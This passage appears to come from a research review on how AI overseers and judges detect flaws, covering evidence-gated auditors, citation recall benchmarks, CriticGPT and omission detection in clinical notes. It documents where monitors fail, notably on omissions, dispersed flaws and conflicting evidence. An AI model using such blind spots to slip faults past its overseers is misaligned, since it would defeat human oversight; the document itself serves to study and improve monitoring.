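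None of the differences between these versions on the 33 flaws was statistically significant. The whole-paper version caught five flaws that ARGUS missed, and ARGUS caught one that the whole-paper version missed (p = 0.22). In the comparison with the target-section version, all six differences on omissions favor the version without the gate, which gives p = 0.03 on the same kind of test. But that subgroup was chosen after seeing the results, and all 33 flaws came from one artificial study. The researchers could trace each missed omission to the gate, which is better evidence than these tests.

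Without the evidence requirement, the false-alarm rate rose to 0.21 when the model read one section in isolation but was zero when it read the whole paper. Having the model read more text may therefore prevent the false alarms that the requirement guards against, at least when the paper is short enough.

The effect of the gate also depends on how strictly a model applies it. GPT-4o found no relevant passage for six of the eleven omissions. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, accepted at least one passage as relevant for ten of them and rated all ten as high risk, so it detected twice as many omissions as GPT-4o. Its false-alarm rate was also higher, at 0.27. Claude Opus 4.8 detected eight omissions, but its false-alarm rate was 0.82, which makes its detections hard to interpret.

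A rule enforced by code can have a very different effect from a similar option in a prompt. Zhang and colleagues gave whole published papers to another version of the auditor and allowed it to answer "unknown", but told it to do so sparingly. It answered "unknown" in one of 275 assessments. On the same papers, the gated pipeline answered "unknown" 38.9% of the time.

### Missing evidence and failed searches

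ARGUS made nearly the opposite mistake on real papers. Deleting a section from the short artificial study often removed every passage with the right vocabulary, so the gate closed. But a full-length paper usually has another section that uses the same words. GPT-4o would label that section partly relevant, find that it lacked the expected evidence, and rate the point as high risk.

Zhang and colleagues compared ARGUS with two human annotators on 55 assessments across five papers. In 22 cases, the search found only partly relevant passages, and ARGUS rated 20 of these as high risk. The annotators rated only two of the 55 as high risk. In the 33 assessments where ARGUS gave a rating, it was more severe than the annotators in 25 and never less severe.

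"Unknown" was also a poor sign that evidence was missing. ARGUS gave that answer for the other 22 assessments, and both annotators found reported evidence in 19 of them. A reader who checked every "unknown" for an omission would therefore usually find evidence that ARGUS had missed.

The researchers tried a correction that lowered high ratings to medium whenever the search results were weak. Exact agreement with the annotators rose from 8 to 25 of the 33 assessments. However, 84% of the annotators' ratings were medium, and an auditor that always answered "medium" would have matched 26. The researchers also designed the correction using the same five papers, so its value on other papers is unknown.

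A gap in a trusted source can also lead judges to dismiss a real fault. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges noticed when a newer internet standard had replaced an older one. They could usually tell from the texts alone. The researchers then added an official record of the standards' status with some of the replacements removed. On 24 such faults, Gemini's detections fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5's from 24 to 10, Claude's from 19 to 12 and Gemma's from 17 to 0.

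Changing the record's wording from "in force" to "no replacement recorded" didn't restore any judge to its earlier level, even though the new wording was accurate. The judges seem to have treated the lack of a recorded replacement as evidence that none existed. The experiment didn't require them to cite the record, so it isn't a test of an evidence rule. But it suggests that an overseer with an official but incomplete log could miss faults that it would have noticed in the transcript.

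### Discarding findings that fail a check

Some systems let a model report freely, then check its findings. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many true findings such a check removes. The paper's system, Heimdallr, looks for vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. One component proposes vulnerabilities, giving for each the location in the code, the conditions for an attack and the supporting reasoning.

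A verifier then checks each proposed attack against the rest of the code. For example, it rejects an attack on one function if the function that calls it has a safeguard. It also merges duplicates and rejects attacks that would need a dishonest administrator or an unreliable outside service. In this setup, the evidence for a flaw is a feasible attack rather than a quotation.

Hu and colleagues ran Heimdallr with and without the verifier on 30 projects from public auditing contests. The table shows false findings as a share of everything the system reported.

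| Model | Detection, with verifier | Detection, without | False findings, with verifier | False findings, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.92% | 92.45% | 47.36% | 76.82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.69% | 84.62% | 49.12% | 86.16% |

The verifier lowered detection for all six models in the study, removing between 15% and 27% of each model's true findings. Most users would probably still want to keep it, because without it about six in seven of the findings from Claude Haiku 4.5 were false.

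The researchers classified the rejected true findings by severity, not by kind of flaw. Of these, 91.89% were of medium or low severity, 8.11% were of high severity and none was critical, which would fit 34 and 3 findings out of 37. These percentages don't show whether the verifier was more likely to reject missing checks or flaws that involve several contracts. Some rejections may also be unrelated to evidence, since the verifier excludes attacks by dishonest administrators however well the auditor documents them.

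Heimdallr's analysis of an attack on the exchange Balancer shows that strong evidence can support a finding about an accumulated effect. The attackers took $128 million by compounding rounding errors over more than 65 small swaps in one transaction. Each error was negligible alone, so quoting a single swap would have proved little. Heimdallr used Z3, a program that solves mathematical constraints, to show that the errors became significant when repeated. Hu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their system, so it doesn't show how common such findings are.

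Requiring machine-checked evidence can exclude most of the flaws that a judge would otherwise report. *ProofPatch* (2026) studies mathematical statements translated into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. The reviewer must decide whether each translation keeps the original meaning. A language-model judge working without machine-checked evidence caught 87.2% of the unfaithful translations. Machine-checked evidence, such as a proof that the translated statement is false, flagged only 8.1%. If every finding had required such evidence, the reviewer could have reported at most 8.1% of the unfaithful translations, however good the judge was.

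The low figure makes sense because a translation can change a statement's meaning and still be true, which would leave Lean with nothing to refute. On the largest group of statements, the evidence was also only slightly more precise than the judge, at 92.8% compared with 90.5%. Its advantage was clearer on graduate-level mathematics, where seven of its eight flags were correct, compared with 40 of the judge's 78.

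*ProofPatch* also tested letting the strictest kind of evidence overrule the judge where it existed, while leaving the judge's other verdicts unchanged. This changed seven verdicts and improved five of them, and recall rose slightly, to 87.8%. For an overseer that is already fairly accurate, this seems a better use of proof than requiring it for every finding.

Strict rules don't always reduce the number of flaws a system finds. *FactReview* (2026) describes a reviewer that checks the claims in research papers against other literature and, where possible, by running the papers' code. The reviewer normally uses a program to turn the evidence into a verdict on each claim. When a language model assigned the verdicts instead, under the same written rules, recall of known issues fell from 76.4% to 71.3%, and the rate of wrongly marking claims as supported rose from 6.8% to 12.4%.

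The difference may depend on who has to supply the evidence. Requiring support for a complaint makes flaws harder to report, while requiring support for a claim before the reviewer accepts it makes flaws harder to overlook. *FactReview* seems closer to the second kind of requirement.

### Evidence for qualities of a whole text

Evidence rules can also vary with the kind of judgement. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a system that scores essays, summaries and other short texts. A language model first turns the scoring guide into a fixed checklist and assigns each item a type, which determines the evidence the item needs.

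| What the item concerns | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| A claim, an example or a grammar error | A quotation from one sentence |
| Organisation, coherence or the development of an argument | A paragraph, with a supporting quotation |
| Tone, creativity or overall flow | A short statement about the whole text, with representative passages |
| A quality that no short quotation can fully justify | A decision with lower confidence, or a flag for human review |

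Single-sentence quotations can leave most of the checklist uncovered. RULERS produced 20 items for one set of argumentative essays. On average, six were of the sentence-quotation type, and the other 14 concerned paragraphs or the whole essay.

The checklist also lets the judge report omissions. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, so it can record that an essay has no counterargument without supplying a quotation. The prompt still requires a fixed number of exact quotations for each broad trait, such as organisation. A quoted sentence can illustrate a problem with the essay's structure without proving that the problem exists.

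Hong and colleagues tested RULERS with and without its evidence stage on four datasets, using GPT-4o-mini. They measured agreement with human scores on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the evidence stage lowered agreement from 0.708 to 0.683 on argumentative essays, from 0.529 to 0.509 on essays by learners of English, from 0.398 to 0.374 on summaries, and from 0.614 to 0.561 on text generated from data.

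All four changes in agreement on overall scores favour keeping the evidence, but none is large compared with its standard error. Because these are overall scores, a judge could get better at grammar and worse at organisation and still show the same result. Still, the experiment gives no sign that a flexible evidence rule makes scoring worse overall.

### Judges that list the evidence and ignore it

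An overseer can also document a problem and then leave it out of its verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) found this in judges that check factual claims against a set of evidence. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. In one case, the evidence refuted the claim that face masks cause hypoxia (a lack of oxygen) in healthy people, but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges read both parts and answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96.

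A conflict of this kind, like a distributed flaw, takes at least two passages to show. Xu tested four individual judges on 150 claims that the dataset labelled as conflicting, and they chose one side in 21 to 48% of cases. They did so even though the prompt described the "conflicting" answer in detail, demonstrated it three times and told them not to reduce a conflict to one side, so the cause wasn't a report format that had no place for conflicts.

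To find out whether the judges had noticed the conflicts, Xu showed them the same evidence in a fresh context and asked only whether it contained both support and refutation, requiring an exact quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra quoted both sides for 29 of the 44 claims where it had wrongly chosen one, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. Both models rarely reported a conflict on claims where they had correctly chosen one side. The other two judges failed a validity check that Xu had set in advance, so their results are unclear.

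These judges could evidently meet a two-quotation rule much of the time. Xu didn't also ask the question without requiring quotations, so the results can't show how many conflicts the rule kept the judges from reporting.

In another test, the judges listed the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict, with the list still in view. They sometimes still chose one side when the evidence conflicted. GPT-5.6 Terra did this in 27 cases, and its own list contained opposing evidence in 18 of them. The same was true in 23 of 33 cases for Claude Sonnet 5, and in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 for the two open-weight models. These lists typically included two opposing items rather than a single stray mention.

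This looks like a weakness in how the models reach a verdict, and an evidence rule alone wouldn't fix it. The result gives people a reason to read the evidence an overseer lists, even when the verdict is reassuring. The error rates depend on the dataset's labels, which Xu didn't confirm with an independent human review.

Combining several judges can hide conflicts as well. Xu examined 27 cases where the panel of three had wrongly chosen one side by majority vote. In 13, two judges had outvoted one that declined to choose a side. When Xu instead let a single vote for "conflicting" decide the verdict, the panel recognised 89% of the conflicts, up from 77%, but its accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence fell from 78% to 67%.

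## Problems a model can judge but not cite or explain

Xu's judges listed conflicting evidence and then ignored it in their verdicts. Models also make the opposite mistake, giving a correct answer with incomplete evidence or none. A strict evidence requirement would discard these correct answers along with the wrong ones. In one benchmark, GPT-5.2 left out part of the evidence for about 30% of its correct answers when they depended on a chain of documents, but never did so when a single document was enough.

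Most studies of this problem test models that answer questions, not overseers that look for flaws. They show what a gate could discard but don't measure how much deployed gates discard. A deployed gate might discard less, for example by accepting partial evidence or sending a finding back for another attempt.

### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT answered questions by browsing the web and citing the pages it used. A year later, researchers at DeepMind trained a model to support its answers with verified quotations. One of those researchers, Maja Trębacz, later worked on CriticGPT and OpenAI's current code reviewer. By 2023, researchers had benchmarks for the quality of a model's citations.

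*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes three ways to produce citations. A model can write them along with the answer, or it can select the evidence first and answer only from that. Alternatively, a second system can search for support after the answer is written.

If an overseer has to choose its quotations before it judges, as in the locked-notes experiment by Tapwal and colleagues, it can't easily report a problem it hasn't quoted. It can judge more freely if another program looks for supporting evidence afterwards, but that program, like the search in ARGUS, may find nothing when the flaw is an omission.

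### Right answers with incomplete citations

Earlier studies of citation quality counted wrong answers, which no citation could support, together with right answers that had poor citations. Buchmann and Gurevych built a benchmark called CITECONTROL to separate the two. Each question comes with about 20 documents, a known answer and a list of the documents needed to verify that answer. Their main measure is citation recall, the share of the needed documents that the model cites, calculated only for questions it answers correctly.

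Suppose a model is asked when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document states that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A model that answers "1960" is wrong, while one that gives the right date but cites only the report of the coup has failed to cite, because the reader still needs evidence that Kinshasa is the capital.

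The table shows citation recall, in percent, for five of the 18 models.

| Model | One document, which contains the answer | One document, yes/no answer | Chain of two to four documents | Two news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 100 | 74.2 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
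| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 |

An indirect link between answer and evidence alone did little to reduce citation accuracy. A document rarely states the answer "yes" explicitly, yet all but the smallest models cited the right document almost every time. Recall fell when the answer depended on several documents. Models usually cited the one that contained the answer and were more likely to omit those needed for earlier steps.

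Most models cited better when neither of two articles contained the answer, for example when they had to work out the time between two events. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that a document containing the answer draws attention away from the others. A judge might likewise quote the grocer's almond milk order but not the earlier agreement.

GPT-5.2 answered about 1,660 of the chain questions correctly but cited incomplete evidence for 504 of them. In those 504 answers, it missed one document on average, but it always cited something, and 89% of its citations were correct. A gate requiring complete proof would therefore have discarded all 504 correct answers, far more than a gate requiring only one relevant document.

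Models may have remembered some answers from training and never needed the documents, but this doesn't seem to be the main cause. On the chain questions, models cited better when they could also answer without the documents. Newer models probably cite more completely, since citation recall generally rose with accuracy across the models and tasks.

Researchers can recover some of the missing evidence from inside the model. Buchmann and Gurevych used attention values, which indicate how strongly the words of an answer draw on each document. For Llama 3.3 70B on the chain questions, the best attention method raised recall from 49.1% to 67.7%. Combining attention, the model's own citations and ordinary text search raised it to 79.1%. Qwen3-32B's recall was lower with attention alone than with its own citations, but the combination raised it from 76.1% to 85.4%.

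These gains are probably larger than a real system would get, because the new methods always returned one more document than the answer key required, while the models had to decide how many to cite. Still, the results suggest that a program could repair many incomplete citations before a gate rejects them.

### Finding the document but not the passage

A rule that requires a verbatim quotation is harder to meet than one that requires only a document citation. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on three sets of questions and required a document number and an exact quotation after every claim.

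With instructions alone, Qwen3-8B scored 58.1 out of 100 for citing the right documents on biomedical questions, but 6.2 for citing the right passages. On questions written by experts in 32 fields, it scored 56.4 for documents and 5.6 for passages. These scores combine precision and recall.

The researchers then added a program that replaced slightly inaccurate quotations with the closest passage in the cited document. This raised the passage score to 24.2 on the biomedical questions and 28.4 on the expert ones. On a third set, of ambiguous general-knowledge questions, the score rose from 12.8 to 61.9.

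Good evidence can get a low passage score, because the score measures agreement with passages that annotators or another model had marked, and a different passage may support the claim just as well. GPT-5.4, as a judge, generally rated the quotations as good support for their claims. A gate that compared quotations with an answer key would therefore reject some valid evidence.

Yeginbergen and colleagues also enforced the rule in two ways. The stricter version let the model generate only words that continued an exact quotation from the document. The looser version accepted a near match and corrected it. In both versions, the model could retry up to three times. If it still failed, the system replied that it couldn't answer from the documents. This procedure is close to an evidence gate, and it sometimes discarded a large share of the answers.

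| | No citations requested | Requested in the prompt | Enforced, near match accepted | Enforced, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, general questions | – | 0.2% | 41.7% | 56.6% |
| Refusals, expert questions | – | 0.1% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Refusals, biomedical questions | – | 0.0% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Score on yes/no questions, biomedical | 38.6 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 63.9 |
| Score on yes/no questions, expert | 49.0 | 60.7 | 48.4 | 38.5 |

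The refusals on general questions are surprising because the researchers had already removed about 350 questions whose documents gave only background. They suspect that many of the remaining documents lacked an explicit statement to quote. Other refusals may have had trivial causes. In one example, the model wrote "culturally responsive" where the source had "culturally responsible", and the exact-match rule would have rejected the quotation.

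Models scored higher on yes/no questions when citations were requested and lower when they were enforced. The higher scores are hard to interpret, because the score of 38.6 when the models weren't citing is low enough to suggest that something else went wrong. The lower scores are more relevant to overseers, who often give yes/no verdicts. When citations were requested but not enforced, the models gave one for only 36% of the biomedical yes/no questions.

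Yeginbergen and colleagues regard the 81.8 as inflated because a correct answer without support doesn't meet their standard. That standard is reasonable for a system that gives medical information, but for an overseer, a gate would discard correct verdicts that lack support. The researchers didn't report how many of the refused answers were right, so the refusal rates are an upper limit on that loss.

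### Correct answers about code with no citation

Some citation failures are only formatting errors. Arafat (2025) asked six open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, 180 questions about 30 Python projects. The prompt required each answer to end with a file name and a line range. Depending on the model, between 62% and 88% of answers met this requirement.

Of the answers without a valid citation, 48% were correct but had no citation at all. Another 28% had a citation in the wrong format, 16% cited code that didn't exist, and 8% cited lines the model hadn't seen. Averaged over the six models, correct answers without citations made up about 12% of all answers.

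Some of these answers would still have been easy to check. One named the class and method that handled web requests but gave no line numbers. Another cited "map.py lines 492-664", which is clear to a person but not in the required format. A gate that recognised only that format would have rejected both.

Arafat's system kept such answers by adding the location of its search's top-ranked passage, which was relevant about 87% of the time. This saves a correct answer, but the reader can't tell whether the model relied on that passage. The system's overall 92% citation accuracy is also a weak guarantee, because it counts any answer with at least one citation that overlaps the retrieved code, whether or not the code supports the answer.

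Evidence can also be incomplete because the search program missed a file, which the model then couldn't cite. About 62% of the questions needed code from more than one file. A search based on wording alone found complete evidence for 58% of these, often missing files that shared few words with the question. When the program also followed import statements, which show the files that each file depends on, it found complete evidence for 82%.

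### Recognising a flaw and stating it

A model might also detect that something is wrong without being able to explain what. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained one model to write summaries on a given topic, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and write a critique describing one, so the judge and the critic had the same knowledge.

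They compared the two abilities by using each to choose between answers:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. As a judge, the model estimates the probability that each answer has a flaw, and the researchers keep the answer with the lower estimate.
3. As a critic, the model writes a critique of each answer. People decide whether each critique is valid and how serious the problem is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious problem.
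4. People rate the quality of the answers that each method kept.

If the judge's choices are better than the critic's, the model can recognise flaws that it doesn't state. A method that can't tell which answer is better would win half its comparisons against a random pick from the same pair. A perfect method would win 75%, because half the time the random pick is the same answer, which counts as half a win.

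OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) found that, for summaries, a model acting as judge made better choices than one acting as critic. The gap stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also got better at recognising flaws. The paper describes the gap as problems that models know about but "can't or don't articulate".

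Among the other tasks, the judge also did better on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which every clause of a formula has to be true, while the critic did better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. In 3-SAT, a single false clause proves the answer wrong, so the flaw is local. The models were still better at recognising a wrong answer than at naming the false clause. The gap therefore isn't specific to structural flaws, and a gate could also discard local flaws that a model has correctly detected.

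Part of the gap for summaries may not reflect knowledge of flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that a judge could recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary is flawed without having found anything wrong. A gate that required an explanation would rightly block that guess. However, the measurement favoured the critic in one way, because people discarded its invalid critiques before they could affect the choice.

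The experiment also suggests that omissions aren't especially hard to put into words. Most of the models' critiques were about something the summary had left out. In one, the model wrote that a summary of a story's setting should mention that the story takes place in a video game. But the models didn't have to attach a quotation to each comment, and missing content is a common fault in summaries. Reviewers of other kinds of work may find omissions much harder to describe.

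### CriticGPT and bugs with one location

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to code. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained on people's ratings of its critiques. Each critique consisted of quoted pieces of code, called highlights, with a comment on each.

Most of the training data came from bugs that contractors inserted into code written by ChatGPT. In one example, a contractor changed a function that makes a list of separate lists so that it repeated the same list instead. A critic can quote the short expression responsible and explain that changing one list would change them all. Contractors had to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, so the bugs were subtle as well as local.

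CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, though they had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. It also invented more problems than they did. Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false claims, so McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure to control the balance:

1. The program adds the marker that opens a highlight, which forces the critic to quote some code and comment on it. It generates four versions.
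2. A second model, trained to predict people's ratings, scores the versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program deletes the last paragraph of each if it contains no highlight, then adds another opening marker.
4. After four rounds, the program has 28 candidate critiques. It chooses the one with the highest predicted rating plus a bonus for each highlight.

A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which contain more reports of both real and invented bugs. The bonus rewards only comments that come with a quotation, so the search favours problems that the critic can link to a piece of code. The deleted paragraphs probably contained little useful information, since the closing paragraph in the published samples usually just said that the issues needed fixing.

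CriticGPT could still report omissions in this format. In one sample, it reported that the code had no error handling for text that couldn't be encoded. It quoted a line that encrypts a message, but only as a place to attach the comment.

The choice of training bugs may have mattered more than the format. Before the researchers added the search procedure, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The researchers don't list those types, but if they included dispersed errors, the training would have taught CriticGPT to leave out structural flaws even without a rule about evidence.

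OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that the work covered errors "that can be pointed out in one place" and left dispersed errors for future work. The code samples were also short, and none involved several files. CriticGPT's success is therefore not evidence of how well critics find dispersed errors.

McAleese and colleagues also returned to the gap between recognising a flaw and stating it. They trained separate models to classify code as sound or tampered with. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

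So a critic can also state flaws that a classifier fails to recognise. The 54% doesn't show which is better overall, because the researchers selected cases where the classifier had failed. They concluded that training a classifier wasn't a good enough way to find out what a model knows, and didn't pursue the question further.

### Newer evidence on unstated errors

No study appears to have repeated the 2022 comparison on current models, but later work helps distinguish flaws that models can't articulate from flaws they can articulate but don't. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested whether models point out a false premise in a question. Without a request to check, GPT-4o did so in 11.0% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 40.5%. The rates were much higher when the prompt told the models to look for errors, so much of the failure to report false premises came from not being asked. Overseers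 are asked to look for faults, but if their instructions name only some kinds, they may not report the others.

Reasoning models can also correct an error without mentioning it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning. The models sometimes still reached the right answer without writing that they had found or corrected a mistake. The researchers identified a pattern in the models' internal activity that accompanied these silent corrections, and they could control error detection by strengthening or weakening it.

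This is the closest recent parallel to the gap Saunders and colleagues found. But a model solving a problem has little reason to mention each correction, so it might well report the same mistake if it were reviewing the work. A gate that accepts only written findings would still miss any mistake that shows up only in the model's internal activity.

Using a different model as the critic may help. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), several models were worse at critiquing their own reasoning than other models' reasoning. The difference was largest for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 36% lower on its own reasoning.

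Research on critics has often covered only errors with a single location. *DeepCritic* (2025) trains models to critique solutions to maths problems step by step. Under its test prompt, the critic must stop at the first error and give the number of that step, or −1 if every step is correct. A critic that doubts the argument as a whole must therefore either blame one step or report that every step is correct.

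## Experiments on finding what is missing

AI overseers often fail to notice omissions even when they don't have to quote evidence. A rule requiring evidence can suppress only the omissions that an overseer would otherwise have reported, so its effect should be measured against the rate at which overseers report omissions without it. In some experiments that rate is so low that a rule would have almost nothing to suppress. The rate is higher when overseers have a list of specific items to look for.

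### Deleted lines in poems, numbers and code

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest kind of omission. It gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, then asked them to list the deleted lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software. A short program could solve the task by comparing the two versions.

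The researchers scored the lists with F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 only when both are perfect. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged 71.2, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0. No model scored above 40 on the software changes.

The researchers also ran a reversed test on three of the models, inserting lines about Harry Potter instead of deleting lines. On poems, the models scored about 99.5 for inserted lines, compared with 30 to 74 for deleted ones. On software changes, they scored at least 86 for insertions and 29 to 36 for deletions.

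The inserted text probably exaggerates this contrast. A line about Harry Potter stands out in code because of its subject, so a model can find it without comparing the copies, while a deletion leaves only ordinary text on either side. Inserting lines by the same poet would have made the comparison fairer.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text. As the model writes, it compares its current state with each earlier piece of text and takes more information from the pieces that match, but a deleted line leaves no text in the copy to match.

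To test the attention explanation, they marked each gap in the copy with the words "missing line". The average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also reveal the location and number of the gaps. An overseer can't use this remedy because it would already have to know where the omissions were to mark them.

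Models did worse when fewer lines were missing. The researchers suspect this is because neighbouring lines are often deleted together when many are missing, so the model can copy out a run of them. The result suggests that an overseer may have trouble finding a single skipped step.

All these scores are for models released by mid-2025, and later models may do much better. Fu and colleagues point out that even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how well a model would do at most oversight, because an overseer seldom has a complete original to compare with the work. The missing item may also be a step in an argument or a piece of evidence instead of a line of text.

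### Omissions in clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* comes closer to real oversight. It concerns AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. In three published audits of these notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. The usual automated check is an LLM judge that reads the transcript and the note and looks for problems.

The researchers needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. They couldn't treat doctors' own notes as complete, because all 98 that they examined differed from the transcript in at least one important way. They therefore built their test in four steps:

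1. A model lists the facts in a transcript without seeing any note, and three further model calls audit the list.
2. Models repair the existing note until it agrees with the list. This becomes the clean note.
3. Models make a flawed version by removing one fact, or by adding or altering one.
4. A panel of models checks each change, and the researchers discard the versions that fail.

Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely passed the check. The others often failed because the note stated the same fact somewhere else. The final set had 500 pairs of clean and flawed notes. In 298 pairs the flawed note had an omission, and in the other 202 it had an added or altered statement. The main tests used 293 of the omissions, all 202 of the other errors, and 112 clean notes.

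In a check of the first step, the model recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had recorded for the same consultations. But no independent clinician has confirmed that the omissions would count as failures in practice, and a good short note may deliberately omit some facts.

The researchers tried eight versions of a simple judge. All were told to check that the transcript supported the note, and some were also told to check that the note was complete. Each version gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and did so either once or eight times. None had to supply a quotation.

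The first measure was how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than its clean version, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.50. The eight judges achieved between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The table shows results for four of the judges and how often each flagged a note without a clean version to compare it with.

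| Judge | Pairs ranked correctly, added or altered | Pairs ranked correctly, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, asked once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, score, asked once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, score, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

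The last two columns matter more in practice because a deployed judge never has the clean version. Even the judge in the last row flagged notes with an omission barely more often than clean ones.

These results describe one GPT-family model that had no reasoning budget and could write at most 1,024 tokens (word fragments). On a smaller set of notes, allowing that model to reason raised the single-score judge's result on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same single-score prompt, flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of clean notes, so a better model does find some omissions unaided. Gemini still did far better on added or altered statements, scoring 0.961 compared with 0.683 on omissions.

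### Remedies that mostly moved the threshold

Telling a judge to look for omissions mainly made it object more often. In the table, adding completeness to the yes/no judge's instructions quadrupled the share of flawed notes it flagged, but the share of clean notes it flagged rose almost as much. Asking for a score instead of a verdict reduced flags on both flawed and clean notes. Asking the judge eight times made it slightly better at ranking pairs, but not enough to make it useful on single notes.

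Explicitly telling the judge to report omissions worked better. The researchers' own production judge, whose prompt said "omissions are NOT errors", flagged 16.4% of notes with an omission. Deleting that line lowered the figure to 13.1%, while adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of clean notes, so the added instruction caught more omissions without raising more false alarms. However, the version with that instruction ranked only 55.6% of the omission pairs correctly.

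The researchers also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps versions that score better. In the main trial, one rewritten prompt scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on new ones.

The winning prompt in an earlier trial was more useful. It told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This didn't work at first because the judge had no room to write out the list, but it worked much better when the researchers gave the judge a reasoning budget with the same prompt.

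### Listing the facts and checking each one

The researchers had independently designed a pipeline around the same idea:

1. A model lists the medically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, producing about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, then grades the rest by importance.
3. A judge marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
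4. The pipeline looks again for every fact marked absent, with quotations to verify the result.
5. A program flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

| | Fact-by-fact pipeline | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
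| What the reader receives | The missing fact, its importance and a quotation from the transcript | A score below 10 |

Both methods still miss most omissions. If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, then at these rates the pipeline would flag about 25 of those notes and about 24 sound ones, while the single prompt would flag about 37 and about 56 respectively. The pipeline's reports would also be much quicker to check. A doctor can look for a named drug allergy in a few seconds, but would have to read the whole transcript to check a low score from the single prompt.

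On the smaller set of notes, giving an ordinary judge the pipeline's list raised its score for ranking omission pairs only from 0.570 to 0.634. Requiring a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list raised the score to 0.786.

The program also has to act on individual verdicts rather than their average. One missing fact among 38 barely changes the average, so coverage averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. When the pipeline used the average to decide, it detected 7.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The rule about critical facts detected 20.6% with the same verdicts and false-alarm rate.

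The pipeline might succeed only because it makes the same kind of list as the method used to build the test. A cruder system with different prompts provides some evidence against this. It checked about 62 facts per consultation and ranked 80.9% of the omission pairs correctly, compared with 71.2% of the pairs with added or altered statements. This reverses the usual pattern of worse performance on omissions, so that weakness depends partly on how the designer sets the task.

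A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. However, the physician was an author of the paper, and the authors work for a company that sells evaluation tools.

The pipeline improved detection of omissions but worsened detection of added or altered statements. Its coverage score ranked only 0.661 of the pairs with these errors correctly, because an invented symptom doesn't remove any fact from the list. The single prompt scored 0.978. A designer using the pipeline would need a second judge to catch both kinds of error.

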